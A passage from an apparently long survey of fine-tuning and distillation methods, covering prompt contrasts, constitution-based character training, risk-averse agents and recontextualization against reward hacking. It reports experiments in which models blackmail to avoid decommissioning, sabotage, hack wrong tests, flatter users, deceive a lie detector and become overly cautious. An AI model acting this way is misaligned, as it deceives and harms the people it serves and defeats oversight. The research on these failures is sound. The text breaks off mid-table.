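Exaggerating a prompt's effect can be useful, because a prompt can shift a model's token scores without changing its answer. In *PromptCD*, Bi, Ge and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-2-7B-Chat false statements, such as that France's official language is English, and told it to answer from them. In one case the prompt raised the score for "English" from 12.2 to 17.1, but "French" still scored about 0.5 higher, so the model's answer didn't change. PromptCD strengthens the prompt's effect without any training by contrasting the token probabilities under a positive and a negative prompt as the model writes. *Direct Diffusion Score Preference Optimization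 via Stepwise Contrastive Policy-Pair Supervision* (2025) trains image models on a similar contrast.

In experiments with trained teachers, Yang, Liu and colleagues weighted the reward 1.25 times as much as the penalty, which corresponds to b = 0.8. Their student averaged 48.0% on four mathematics competitions, compared with 46.0% for its teacher. At a weight of 1.5, or b ≈ 0.67, training could become unstable and results could get worse. The researchers suggest that the student was exploiting tokens whose log-ratios were inflated by bias.

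Fang, Wang and Pei (2026), in *D²-OPD*, point out that a fixed weight can move the target much further from the teacher at one token than at another. They instead put a hard limit on the KL divergence between the exaggerated target and the teacher at each token. In the example, a limit of 0.1 nats on whole responses would stop the exaggeration near b = 0.62, with lectures at about 8%. Their full method, which also changes the direction of exaggeration, beat the strongest alternative by up to 9.45 points in mathematics. Their teachers, too, were trained models rather than prompted ones.

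With a contrastive reward, the positive prompt's probabilities still go on top of the ratio, but the negative prompt's go underneath:

p(response | question) × [p(response | positive prompt, question) ÷ p(response | negative prompt, question)]^(1/b)

At b = 1, this equals the positive-prompted model only if the negative prompt has no effect. In the example, it gives 98.3% corrections, compared with 88% for the honesty prompt alone. This difference may partly explain why DLMA's model beat the prompted one. It also means that, with a penalty weight of 1, the student no longer matches the behavior the developer saw when testing the positive prompt.

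### Correct and incorrect hints

*RLCSD* (Pan, Tao and colleagues, 2026) applies the contrast to the privileged teachers described in the previous section, which see a worked solution. It first measures how much a solution changes the probability of each token in a student's response. The average change was 0.263 for style tokens such as "Wait" and "Therefore" but 0.083 for numbers, operators and other mathematical content, so training on this shift teaches mostly style.

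RLCSD gives the teacher a correct solution and, separately, an incorrect one from the student's failed attempts. Both prompts use the same surrounding text, which presents the solution as correct. Subtracting one log-probability from the other cancels much of the change in style caused by seeing any solution at all.

Contrasting with a single incorrect solution can reward a mistake, because there are many ways to get a problem wrong. Suppose the student makes an arithmetic mistake, and the teacher gives the mistaken token a probability of 0.05 when shown the correct solution. If the incorrect solution contains the same mistake, the teacher might give that token 0.80, and the contrast, log(0.05 ÷ 0.80) = −2.77, correctly discourages the mistake. If the incorrect solution goes wrong elsewhere, the teacher might give the token only 0.01, and the contrast becomes +1.61, which encourages the mistake.

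Pan and colleagues average the teacher's probabilities over several incorrect solutions, four in their main experiments. If only one of the four contains the student's mistake, the average is about 0.21 and the contrast is −1.42, which has the right sign. The averaging has to come before the logarithm. Averaging the four logarithms would give +0.51, because the three very low probabilities would outweigh the high one.

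When a language model picked the least similar incorrect solution for each failed response, the contrast had the wrong sign on average for 51% of those responses. Averaging over several solutions cut that share to under 8%. The 51% is a deliberate worst case, so a randomly chosen solution should do better. In training, using a single random solution lowered Qwen3-4B's average score from 78.4% to 76.8% on mathematics and from 68.2% to 64.4% on logic puzzles.

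Even after averaging the contrast, the researchers use it only to adjust how much credit or blame each token gets. A program decides whether the response was good by checking its final answer. Using the contrast alone lowered the scores to 75.7% and 62.4%, the largest drop from removing any one component. A developer training for honesty or tact has no such program to correct the contrast when it is wrong.

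Across four models, RLCSD beat reinforcement learning on final answers alone by 0.1 to 1.4 points in mathematics and by 3.3 to 7.4 points on logic puzzles. Adding the contrast to two older distillation methods raised their averages by 0.1 to 1.4 points. The contrast therefore helps other methods too, but most of its benefit came in RLCSD, which was designed around it.

### What a contrast removes and what it keeps

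If both prompts multiply a response's probability by the same factor, that factor cancels in the ratio. For example, if two prompts make responses more formal to the same degree, the contrast won't reward formality. Any effect that differs between the prompts stays in the reward, whether or not the developer intended it.

In the example, a dishonesty prompt might make the model lecture more often than it does with no prompt, because the dishonesty prompt also mentions honesty. It might instead suppress lectures almost completely. The table compares these two cases with a reward that uses no negative prompt. In the second case, the dishonesty prompt gives 95% agreement, 4.99% correction and 0.01% lectures.

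| Honesty prompt compared with | Reward for a lecture | Lectures at b = 1 | At b = 0.5 | At b = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No prompt | +3.00 | 2.0% | 17.0% | 94.4% |
| Dishonesty prompt with 1% lectures | +0.69 | 0.05% | 0.01% | under 0.001% |
| Dishonesty prompt with 0.01% lectures | +5.30 | 2.7% | 24.4% | 97.6% |

The first dishonesty prompt almost eliminates the lectures. The second describes the opposite of honesty just as well, but it makes lectures more common than using no negative prompt does. A developer can't tell from reading the prompts which one will reduce lectures, and has to look at what the model does under each.

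Opposite instructions don't always have opposite effects. Bi and colleagues found that prompts to rely on the supplied text mainly raised the probability of the answer in that text. Prompts to rely on memory mainly raised the probability of the remembered answer and barely changed that of the answer in the text. Contrasting the two kinds of prompt therefore combines two different effects.

The alternative harmlessness prompts that Liu and colleagues tried differ in more than harmlessness. Both ask for helpful and detailed responses, so the effect of that request should largely cancel. But the positive prompt also has ten rules, which cover political neutrality, copyright and citing sources as well as safety. A model trained on this contrast could become more reluctant to take a political position, even if the developer only wanted it to be harmless. The two prompts used in their main experiments,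 taken from RLCD, are much closer in form. One asks for a "law-abiding, ethical, inoffensive response" and the other for an "illegal, unethical, toxic response".

Even when opposing prompts are worded similarly, the responses may differ in more than the intended trait. RLCD's helpfulness prompts differ by little more than "helpful" and "unhelpful", but a model may also treat longer answers as more helpful. When asked what Thomas Edison invented, the context-distilled model answered "The light bulb", while the RLCD model wrote about 130 words. Yang, Klein and colleagues present the longer answer as more comprehensive, and it is, but a user with a simple question may have preferred the short one.

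A developer who reads through preference pairs selected by a prompt contrast may miss a trait that the model will learn from them. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes Logit-Linear Selection, a method by Aden-Ali and colleagues that scores existing preference pairs by how much a system prompt increases a model's preference for the chosen response over the rejected one. The highest-scoring pairs look unrelated to the prompt, yet DPO on them produces the behavior the prompt describes, even in a different model. The 2026 paper used a 1-billion-parameter model to select 25,000 of about 740,000 pairs this way to pass on sycophancy or misalignment. DLMA's score was no better than chance at judging individual pairs of outside text, but a signal too weak to judge one pair can still add up over thousands of selected pairs.

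## Training a model on the behavior a written constitution produces

A constitution is a written description of the values or character a model should have. A worked solution or a set of labeling rules applies to one task, but a constitution is meant to guide the model even in situations it doesn't list. It can be used in training in several ways.

A judge can apply a written constitution to a model's responses. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model criticizes and revises its own responses according to written principles. A model then compares pairs of responses against the principles, and its choices replace human labels.

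OpenAI's deliberative alignment (2024) trains models to reason through written safety rules before they answer. A model with the rules in its prompt generates examples of reasoning and answers, and OpenAI removes the rules from the prompts before fine-tuning on these examples. This is a form of context distillation, because the fine-tuned model has to recall the rules without seeing them.

More recent methods put a description of a whole character in the teacher's prompt. Developers can also train a model on documents about the constitution, such as articles and stories. But Askell and colleagues showed with their list of numbers that training on a text has a different effect from putting it in a prompt, so a model trained on these documents may learn what the constitution contains without acting on it.

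### Open Character Training

AI companies train the characters of their assistants but don't publish the full details. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) released the first open version of the technique. They wrote 11 constitutions of about ten first-person statements each, for characters including a humorous assistant, a loving one and a deliberately harmful one. They then trained Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B on each constitution in two stages.

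The first stage is DPO on pairs of responses. GLM-4.5-Air, a much larger model than the student, writes the preferred response with the constitution in its system prompt and instructions to embody it. The student writes the rejected response to the same question with no such instructions. The questions come from a general dataset and from a new set related to the statements in each constitution.

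The two responses in a pair therefore come from different models, only one of which had a constitution. DPO can't separate these differences, so it also teaches the student to write like GLM. RLCD avoided this problem by having one model answer under both prompts.

In the second stage, which the researchers call introspection, the student writes its own training data. It answers ten questions about its character 1,000 times each, then holds 2,000 conversations with a copy of itself. The researchers fine-tune it on all 12,000 transcripts. When asked for a biography, a Llama model with the nonchalant character wrote that its name stood for "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI" and listed "eight guiding principles".

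To test how well the characters persisted, the researchers told the models to drop any role-play and respond as their real selves. A classifier then predicted which of the 11 characters each response came from. Characters that came only from a system prompt often disappeared. Activation steering, which adds a vector to the model's activations, preserved the characters well in Llama and Gemma but poorly in Qwen. The fully trained models kept their characters best on average.

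Introspection made the most difference when a conversation started out of character. In this test, the original model answered a question, and the trained model had to continue after the user wrote "Tell me more." The classifier's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.79 for Llama after DPO alone and 0.95 after both stages. For Qwen it rose from 0.66 to 0.86, and for Gemma from 0.84 to 0.95.

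Some of the other evidence depends on GLM, which judged the trained models more coherent than the prompted ones in 89% of comparisons for Llama, 93% for Qwen and 57% for Gemma. Since GLM also wrote the preferred training responses, it may favor models that learned its style. Maiya and colleagues acknowledge that using models as judges may introduce bias and circularity.

They also gave each model pairs of traits, drawn from about 150, and recorded which trait it chose to express. The average rank correlation between the three models' trait preferences was 0.44 before training and 0.87 after training on the loving constitution. The preferences may have converged because all three models learned the same character from the text, or because they had the same teacher.

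Training had little effect on most tests of general ability, except for the harmful character, whose constitution calls for misleading advice. But after Qwen was trained on the constitution for a character that is supposed to tell hard truths, its score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell from 54.7% to 47.9%. The loving constitution lowered the score by a similar amount, so the training procedure may have caused the drop, not the constitution's text.

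### Training models to be risk-averse

*Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) studies risk aversion, a trait for which a developer can calculate the correct answer, whereas it is hard to say exactly how a loving assistant should answer a question. The researchers chose this trait because of a proposal for dealing with AI agents whose goals turn out to conflict with ours. If such an agent strongly preferred a small, reliable payment to a risky attempt at gaining far more, people could afford to pay it to cooperate.

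The target agent values a change of x dollars in its own resources as:

u(x) = −e^(−0.01x)

The value of a gamble to this agent is its certainty equivalent, the guaranteed amount it would consider equally good:

certainty equivalent = −100 × ln(average of e^(−0.01x))

For a coin flip that pays $100 or nothing, the average is 0.5 × 0.368 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.684, and the certainty equivalent is about $38. The agent takes the flip over a sure $37 but not over a sure $39. A risk-neutral agent would value the flip at $50.

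The target agent still accepts good bets. It values a 75% chance of $600 at about $138, so it prefers that gamble to a sure $5. But it would take a sure $11 over a 10% chance of $100,000, so it would be cheap to pay. A larger prize would hardly raise the value it puts on that second gamble, because e^(−0.01x) is already close to zero.

The researchers wrote 12 constitutions with the same eight core statements, including the formula. They varied the wording, the number of worked examples (none, two or four) and whether the text listed the utility of several amounts. A declarative constitution begins "I am risk-averse with respect to the resources under my control". The procedural version describes what the model does in a situation and begins "Whenever a decision touches the resources under my control".

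The teacher was a frozen copy of the student's starting model with the constitution in its system prompt. The student answered 960 open-ended questions about uncertain decisions, such as whether to leave a stable job for a less secure one with a raise. None of the questions offered a set of gambles with stated probabilities. Training used on-policy distillation with reverse KL, a rank-32 adapter and 500 steps of 128 responses each.

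The main test used only such menus. A second test changed the format by hiding the decision in a larger piece of work, requiring a tool call, giving probabilities in words or asking the model to divide a budget. The table shows how often each model made the target agent's choice. The student in each row is the one that did best on the menus out of twelve.

| Model | Menus, no prompt | Menus, teacher | Menus, student | New formats, no prompt | New formats, teacher | New formats, student |
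|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 44.3% | 84.6% | 53.7% | 55.3% | 82.2% | 89.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 18.7% | 85.8% | 39.3% | 28.1% | 91.9% | 95.0% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 9.7% | 87.3% | 85.6% | 47.2% | 73.3% | 77.2% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 13.8% | 87.8% | 90.5% | 52.6% | 84.5% | 75.0% |

Choosing the best student inflates the menu results. Across all 12 constitutions, the students averaged 49% for the smaller Qwen model and 32% for the larger one, and 77% for the smaller Gemma model and 69% for the larger one.

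For comparison, the researchers also trained models directly on low-stakes menus. In the new formats, the best of these scored at most 57% with either Qwen model, far below the students that had learned from a constitution. With the two Gemma models, the best scored 85% and 83%, higher than the constitution students. Training on a description of a character therefore generalized better than training on examples for only two of the four models.

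Gemma-4-31B's student scored higher than its prompted teacher on the menus, and the other three students scored higher than theirs in the new formats. Most of these differences are under four points and come from one training run each, so they are weak evidence that students can improve on their teachers, though the smaller Qwen model's seven-point lead over its teacher is more convincing.

Oddly, the larger Qwen student chose correctly 39% of the time on menus and 95% of the time in the new formats. The menus came with a system prompt containing instructions to think briefly and return only the label of the choice, which may have stopped the student from doing the calculation. The new formats had no system prompt, and the student's median response to the budget questions was about 2,450 tokens long. The teachers had the same menu prompt, but they also had a constitution with instructions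 to write the calculation out.

**Training length and model family.** The Gemma models improved mostly late in training. The best Gemma-4-31B student reached 21% on the menus after training on 2 million tokens of its own responses, 31% after 4 million, and 74% after 8 million. A developer who stopped at 2 million would have concluded that the method barely worked. The smaller Qwen model peaked after 1 or 2 million tokens and then declined slightly.

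Dhoot and colleagues attribute this difference to the model family. But the adapter left out parts of many attention layers in the Qwen models, so the families didn't receive quite the same training.

The training loss was no guide to how well the trait transferred. At the end of training, the best student of the larger Qwen model was closer to its teacher than Gemma-4-31B's was, at about 0.012 nats per token compared with 0.021. It still did much worse on the menus. The loss measures agreement only on the student's answers to the training questions, and those contained no menus.

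Constitutions with declarative wording produced better students than those with procedural wording in all four models. The average advantage on the menus was 23 points for Gemma-4-31B and between 4 and 6 points for the others. The prompted Gemma-4-31B teachers, however, averaged about 87% with declarative wording and 86% with procedural wording, so a developer who tested these prompts on the menus would have had no reason to expect a difference in the students.

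Dhoot and colleagues suggest that "I am risk-averse" is evidence about the model's character, while a procedure applies to a particular situation. The procedures may also have changed the teacher's behavior less on the open-ended training questions, which rarely contained a gamble to calculate.

More detail didn't reliably help. With Gemma-4-31B, students averaged 77% without worked examples, 61% with two and 68% with four. Listing utility values raised the average by 11 points for that model but lowered it by 6 for Gemma-4-12B.

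**Excessive caution.** The Gemma-4-31B student with the highest menu score learned to be too cautious, even though its constitution included the words "I am risk-averse, not timid". On 64 questions where the target agent would accept a favorable gamble, it scored 0%, while its teacher and the untrained model scored 100%. When asked how much of a budget to risk, it typically answered "zero" without any calculation.

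The main menus couldn't reveal this mistake because they offered no option that only an overly cautious agent would choose. The training questions probably couldn't correct it either, because without numbers, a carefully calibrated adviser and a timid one would often give the same advice about a job or a research budget. The student learned caution from behavior that fit both kinds of adviser.

On a separate set of menus that did include overly cautious options, the student's score fell to 61.5%, compared with 82.0% for the untrained model and 94.9% for the teacher. A developer who tested only the teacher would have missed this drop.

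**Effects on other behavior.** The constitutions also limit the model's caution to its own resources and tell it to follow a user's preferences when handling the user's money. After training, the best Gemma-4-31B student made the risk-averse choice much more often with its own computing time (81%, up from 23%) but only slightly more often with a user's money (26%, up from 21%). The small increase for a user's money may be what the constitution called for, though Dhoot and colleagues treat it as weak transfer. Gemma-4-12B's best student distinguished less between the two cases, and its rate for a user's money rose from 23% to 57%.

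All four models also became more likely to prefer an immediate reward to a larger, later one. Averaged over the 12 students, this preference rose from 55% to 68% in the smaller Qwen model and from 33% to 72% in the larger one. It rose from 25% to 43% in the smaller Gemma model and from 7% to 26% in the larger one. The constitutions contain nothing about timing, but a model might associate caution with taking a reward while it is available.

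The researchers trained each model on an unrelated character, who looks after a small-town mineral collection, to separate the effect of the constitution's content from the effect of distillation. This training raised the larger Qwen model's preference for immediate reward to 53%, so distillation accounts for part of that model's increase. Gemma-4-31B's preference stayed at 6%, which suggests that the risk-averse content caused the shift in that model.

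### Training on reasons and on documents

A constitution can also help produce better training examples. In *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Anthropic tried to stop Claude models from taking harmful actions in fictional dilemmas. In one, an AI agent faces decommissioning and has information about an engineer's affair that it could use for blackmail. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 took the harmful action, averaged over tests of blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

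| Additional training | Size of dataset | Harmful actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Good behavior in similar dilemmas | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Good behavior, written under an ethical prompt | about 30 million tokens | 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Advice to users facing ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

Every example in the first two datasets showed the model declining to do harm. For the second, Kutasov and colleagues gave the model a system prompt about values such as honesty and transparency, then deleted the prompt before training. The resulting responses discussed ethics more explicitly. The researchers conclude that the reasons for an action matter more than the action, although the prompt may have improved the responses in other ways.

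The advice dataset is less similar to the test, because the user faces the dilemma and Claude only discusses it. Training on it matched the effect of training on a dataset 28 times its size. It also improved results on a broader assessment of misaligned behavior more than training on dilemmas that resembled the test did.

That result depended on rewriting as well as prompting. A model first drafted each piece of advice under a prompt that encouraged it to follow the constitution. Another instance of Claude then rewrote the draft using the relevant section of the constitution. When the researchers skipped the rewriting and used the drafts, which are what a prompted teacher would ordinarily supply, the rate of harmful actions was 19%, close to where it had started.

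Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution, including imitation blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts, along with stories about AIs that behave well. Training on a large collection of these documents and stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although none of the stories was specifically about blackmail. Documents also taught the constitution's contents better than conversations containing the same information. The researchers suggest this is because models usually learn facts from documents, while a conversation may teach them that the assistant makes up answers about itself.

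In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) examined this approach in a more controlled setting. Midtraining comes between a model's initial training on general text and its post-training. The researchers invented a world in which AI clerks assign crews to trading ships. One set of documents described clerks who followed a charter of fair-allocation rules, and another described clerks who maximized profit.

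After midtraining, the models learned the job from 8,192 examples in which the charter and the profit motive led to the same choice. The researchers then tested them on cases where the two conflicted. GLM-4.5-Air followed the charter 90% of the time if trained on the charter documents, and chose profit 92% of the time if trained on the other documents. Documents can therefore determine what a model learns from ambiguous examples, although a few contrary examples in later training undid the effect.

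Documents were less effective at teaching rules that the examples left out. In another experiment by Baines and colleagues, the examples demonstrated five of the charter's seven clauses, and the models learned those five fully. GLM-4.5-Air complied with the other two clauses 53% of the time after training on the charter documents and 19% without that training. For Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 37% and 26%. Part of this gain came from demonstrations inside the documents, since it shrank when the researchers replaced them with general descriptions of the same clauses.

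The result was worse in a second setting, where the models read about a fictional version of Python and then trained on code that followed half of its unusual rules. Their use of the other rules declined during that training.

Other evidence on midtraining is mixed. Baines and colleagues report that earlier work found benefits from constitution-based midtraining in several settings, but weaker ones when a model had to resist pressure. According to their summary, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* found that the effects tended to disappear after reasoning training, and found no clear improvement on more realistic tests.

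Kutasov and colleagues warn that training directly on situations like those in a test might not generalize well. When they tried it, harmful actions became rarer in the test, but misaligned behavior did not become rarer on separate automated checks. They chose the advice dataset, the best of many they tried, partly because it generalized.

Approaches other than training on a constitution can also have broad effects. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI researchers rewarded beneficial traits in realistic scenarios and found improvements outside the training domains.

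### Whether a prompted character is only a role

A prompt can make a model write like Charles Darwin without changing what it treats as true. If a constitution works the same way, the teacher may be acting out its idea of a risk-averse or loving assistant. A student trained on that performance could learn exaggerated mannerisms, or behavior that fits the role but not the developer's intent.

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tested this in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* with 10 historical figures and 5 generic characters from the past. They collected false statements that each character would have believed, such as Darwin's belief that light travels through a substance called the luminiferous aether. They used a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, to estimate whether the model represented each statement as true. On their scale, the average false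 statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1.

With a system prompt, Llama 3.3 70B identified itself as the character every time, but its internal representation of truth changed little. Fine-tuning on 300 in-character answers moved the false beliefs only 0.05 toward the true end of the scale, while Open Character Training moved them 0.12.

The difference was larger in conversation. The researchers wrote a reply for the model that stated one of the character's false beliefs, then asked the model whether it was sure. The fine-tuned model defended the belief 14% of the time, compared with 62% for the model trained with Open Character Training. The fine-tuned model also reasoned from the belief in 35% of follow-up questions, compared with 70% for the other model.

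Character training therefore changed more than the model's voice, but its view of the facts stayed much closer to the original model's than to the character's. By comparison, training that made the same model broadly malicious moved false statements about historical atrocities by 0.28.

The researchers tested the trained models with the character's system prompt in place, so the results don't show how much of the character would remain without it. The probe may also respond to how plausible a statement sounds in context. And a constitution mostly describes preferences, such as caution with money, which a model could acquire without changing any belief about the world.

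For preferences, comparing a model's description of itself with its choices is more direct. In the risk-aversion study, the larger Qwen model's students with declarative constitutions agreed with risk-averse statements about 95% of the time but made the risk-averse choice on only 34% of the menus. Kutasov and colleagues found a related gap in Claude, which answered differently when asked what "Claude" thinks than when asked what "you" think. The gap remained even in Claude Opus 4.5.

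## Generating responses under one prompt and training on them under another

Recontextualization generalizes context distillation by letting the developer replace the prompt before training instead of only removing it. *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification* (Azarbal, Gillioz and colleagues, 2025) uses it against reward hacking, in which a model earns a high training reward by exploiting a flaw in the reward instead of doing the intended task. The model generates responses under a prompt that discourages the misbehavior, then is trained on them as if they were responses to a prompt that permits it.

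The method suits rewards that a developer knows are flawed but can't easily fix. For example, human raters tend to favor flattery, so a reward learned from their judgments encourages sycophancy. Collecting more judgments of the same kind wouldn't help.

### One training step

A single step has four parts:

1. The developer adds an instruction such as "be honest to the user", and the model generates responses.
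2. The flawed reward scores the responses as usual.
3. The developer replaces the instruction with a more permissive one, such as "lie to the user", or simply removes it.
4. Training makes the high-scoring responses more likely under the new prompt.

Ordinary reinforcement learning uses the same prompt to generate responses and to train on them. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) discusses recontextualization alongside inoculation prompting, which changes only the training prompt.

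The earlier example shows why the combination of prompts matters. The model agreed with false statements 60% of the time without a prompt, 10% with an honesty prompt and 90% with a dishonesty prompt. Suppose a flawed reward makes each agreement twice as likely as any other response to enter the training data.

| Generation prompt | Training prompt | Agreement under the training prompt before training | Agreement in the training data |
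|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 60% | 75% |
| Honesty | Honesty | 10% | 18% |
| Honesty | None | 60% | 18% |
| Honesty | Dishonesty | 90% | 18% |
| Dishonesty | None | 60% | 95% |

When generation and training use the same prompt, the data always contain more agreement than the model already produces under that prompt, so training makes agreement more common, even with the honesty prompt. If the responses come from the honesty prompt and training uses a different one, the data contain much less agreement than the model would otherwise produce, and training reduces agreement.

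The table covers only behavior under the training prompt. Training with the dishonesty prompt helps ordinary users only if the improvement also appears in conversations without that prompt.

### Reversing the order

The last row of the table reverses the contrast, and agreement rises to 95%. Filtering every agreement out of the data may not prevent this. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, an online post by some of the same researchers, tested a perfect filter on code and found that hacking still increased.

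The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems with several tests, one of which was wrong. To pass every test, a program had to treat the wrong test's input as a special case. A system prompt encouraged the model to do this, and it did so 28% of the time. The researchers sampled ten responses to each problem and kept only honest solutions. They also checked many of the 146 remaining examples by hand and removed two or three hacks that an AI judge had missed.

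After the researchers fine-tuned the model on these examples without the system prompt, it hacked significantly more often than before on new problems of the same kind. When they kept the system prompt during training, hacking fell.

This probably happened because the filter checked the final code but not the reasoning before it. The model mentioned the tests in half of the reasoning traces, stated an intention to pass them in 32%, and pointed out that one was wrong in 20%. Such reasoning is a response to a system prompt about passing tests, so training on it without that prompt teaches the model to think about passing tests when nobody has asked it to.

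Another possible cause is subliminal learning, in which a model acquires a trait from another model's outputs that seem unrelated to that trait. This usually requires both models to share a base model, so the researchers trained other OpenAI models on the same examples. Hacking rose in GPT-4o but fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had already hacked often before the training. But every model hacked more after training without the system prompt than after training with it, so subliminal learning can't be the whole explanation.

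Training on the code without the reasoning would be a more direct test. The evidence so far comes from one coding task and a multiple-choice version of it.

### Experiments with flawed rewards

**Gameable evaluation criteria.** In the first experiment by Azarbal and colleagues, users gave the model a writing task or other task and said how they would grade the result, for example by counting keywords. GPT-4.1-mini wrote 50 responses to each request, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the one that scored best by the user's criterion. A separate judge rated how much the trained model exploited such criteria, from 0 to 10.

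Ordinary training increased this hack score. Generating with a prompt against exploitation and training with a prompt that encouraged it lowered the score by 0.34 from its starting point, while response quality stayed at about 9.2 out of 10. When the test prompt encouraged exploitation, the model scored 3.97 after ordinary training and 2.22 after recontextualization. Generating with a prompt that encouraged exploitation and training without that encouragement raised the score by 1.3 to 1.85 points.

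Using the prompt against exploitation in both steps also increased hacking. Heavy selection helps explain this. If only 1% of responses exploited the criterion, about 39% of requests would still have at least one exploit in a sample of 50, and selecting by reward would tend to pick it.

**Coding with an incorrect test.** The second experiment used basic Python problems with three visible tests, the first of which was always wrong. The reward was the number of tests a program passed, so programs earned the highest reward by handling the wrong test as a special case. The researchers again selected high-scoring responses from GPT-4.1-mini and fine-tuned the model on them.

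Ordinary training produced hacks in up to about 33% of solutions. The best recontextualized model generated responses under an instruction to write general solutions, then trained on them under an instruction to do anything to pass the tests. It hacked about 11% of the time and solved more than 53% of problems. When the test prompt included an instruction to hack, ordinary training led to hacks in over 60% of solutions and correct answers in under 15%. Recontextualization kept hacks below 35% and correct answers above 35%.

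Recontextualization also improved behavior when the researchers took one response per problem without selecting for reward. Part of the benefit therefore comes from copying the better-prompted model, as in context distillation.

**Sycophancy.** The third experiment trained Qwen3-8B-Base for three rounds, each time generating responses, selecting the best and fine-tuning on them. The researchers built the flaw into the reward:

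training reward = quality + 0.25 × sycophancy

intended reward = quality − 0.25 × sycophancy

Another model rated both qualities. Half of the questions invited sycophancy, and the rest were general requests.

On questions that invited sycophancy, recontextualization matched the quality of ordinary training and made the model less sycophantic. The best version generated responses with an instruction to avoid sycophancy and trained on them with a neutral prompt. On general questions, such as a request for baby shower ideas, ordinary training hadn't increased sycophancy because there was little opportunity for it. Across both kinds of question, recontextualized models scored up to about 6% higher than the ordinarily trained model on the intended reward.

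### The importance ratio and the correction

Azarbal and colleagues also tested recontextualization on deception. They trained Llama-3.1-8B using a detector that caught 70% of lies and a reward that favored the lies it missed. In the original results, ordinary training raised the deception rate by as much as 48.6 percentage points. Generating responses with an honesty prompt and training on them with a neutral one lowered it by 1.7 points.

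They compared recontextualization with stronger KL penalties. A penalty strong enough to prevent deception also kept the model from increasing its reward as much as the recontextualized model did. But they later found that much of recontextualization's advantage in this experiment came from a detail of the training algorithm.

The algorithm was Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). It generates several responses to each question and gives each an advantage, which is positive if the response scored above the group's average and negative if below. For each token, it multiplies the response's advantage by an importance ratio, which is the token's probability under the model being updated divided by its probability under the earlier model that generated the response. To keep each update small, GRPO uses clipping, which ignores a token with a positive advantage if its ratio is above a fixed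 range, often 0.8 to 1.2, and a token with a negative advantage if its ratio is below that range.

The deception experiment originally used this ratio:

original ratio = p(response | training prompt, updated model) ÷ p(response | generation prompt, earlier model)

The two prompts can make this ratio differ greatly from 1 before the model has changed. In the running example, suppose each response is a single token, generated under the honesty prompt and trained on under the dishonesty prompt. An agreement then has a ratio of 0.90 ÷ 0.10 = 9, so clipping removes its update if the flawed reward favors it. A correction has a ratio of 0.09 ÷ 0.88, or about 0.1, so clipping removes its update if the reward penalizes it. GRPO therefore loses some of the updates that would have made the model less honest.

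Much of the benefit didn't depend on the prompts' meaning. Random prompts also moved many ratios outside the clipping range, and they did about as well as the honesty and lying prompts. Ordinary training did about as well too when the researchers gave it a similarly skewed set of ratios. Clipping discarded many updates, so the model learned less from the flawed reward. The comparison with KL penalties can't show that changing the prompt works better than a penalty, because clipping was also limiting how much the model learned.

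*ADaPT* (2026) describes a similar problem in a method that trains models to choose a reasoning mode with their first token. The researchers sampled that token from a fixed distribution instead of from the model. The token's ratio then left the allowed range so often that the model learned almost nothing about which mode to choose. This was a defect to fix, unlike in the deception experiment, where the lost updates happened to help.

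Azarbal and colleagues now recommend using the training prompt in both places:

recommended ratio = p(response | training prompt, updated model) ÷ p(response | training prompt, earlier model)

This ratio starts at 1 whatever the two prompts are, and changes only as the model does.

The standard justification for the original choice is that the denominator should describe how the response was actually sampled. *Do Not Step Into the Same River Twice* (2025) uses hints to help a model solve problems it had failed, then trains it without the hints, and keeps the hint in the denominator for this reason. *Beacon* (2026) does the same in training models to reason about images, partly to stabilize training.

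But a complete correction of this kind would undo recontextualization. Multiplying the honesty prompt's 10% agreement by 9 gives 90%, and multiplying its 88% corrections by 0.09 ÷ 0.88 gives 9%. These are the dishonesty prompt's rates, so the weighted data would look as if the dishonesty prompt had generated them. Azarbal pointed out in an online discussion that, with the recommended ratio, the update contains no information about the generation prompt except what can be inferred from the response.

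This correction doesn't affect the results on evaluation criteria, coding and sycophancy, because those experiments fine-tuned models on selected responses and used no importance ratio. The abstract for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning lists all three and adds a setting in which models could overwrite the function that evaluates their code, but it no longer lists lying to users.

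It is less certain how much the meaning of the training prompt matters. In the experiment on evaluation criteria, irrelevant prompts didn't prevent hacking, but Azarbal has said they had an effect in a couple of other settings. An irrelevant prompt can work like a trigger, so the model learns to misbehave mainly when that text is present.

### Costs and limits

Recontextualization trains a model on responses generated under a different prompt, which the model might rarely produce under the training prompt. This can slow learning, and if the reward was sound, there may be no benefit to make up for it. When Azarbal and colleagues repeated the deception experiment with a detector that caught 95% of lies, ordinary training reduced deception from 11.2% to 4.4%, while generating with a neutral prompt and training with the lying prompt reduced it to 6.0%. The difference is small given standard errors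 of about 0.7 points each, but the recontextualized model also received less of the intended reward, 1.71 compared with 1.90.

Recontextualized training can also teach a model to ignore instructions. At the start of the deception experiment, only 25% of the model's responses were deceptive, but training with the lying prompt put an instruction to lie before every response, so most early examples showed the model disobeying it. Accuracy on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows checkable instructions, started at 68%. It stayed around 65% in the best ordinary runs but fell to about 51% in the worst recontextualized run. These runs used the original ratio, so the recommended version may affect accuracy differently.

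The loss was smaller in the sycophancy experiment, which did not have this problem. AlpacaEval, the other test in the table, measures the general quality of responses to instructions.

| Training | IFEval | AlpacaEval |
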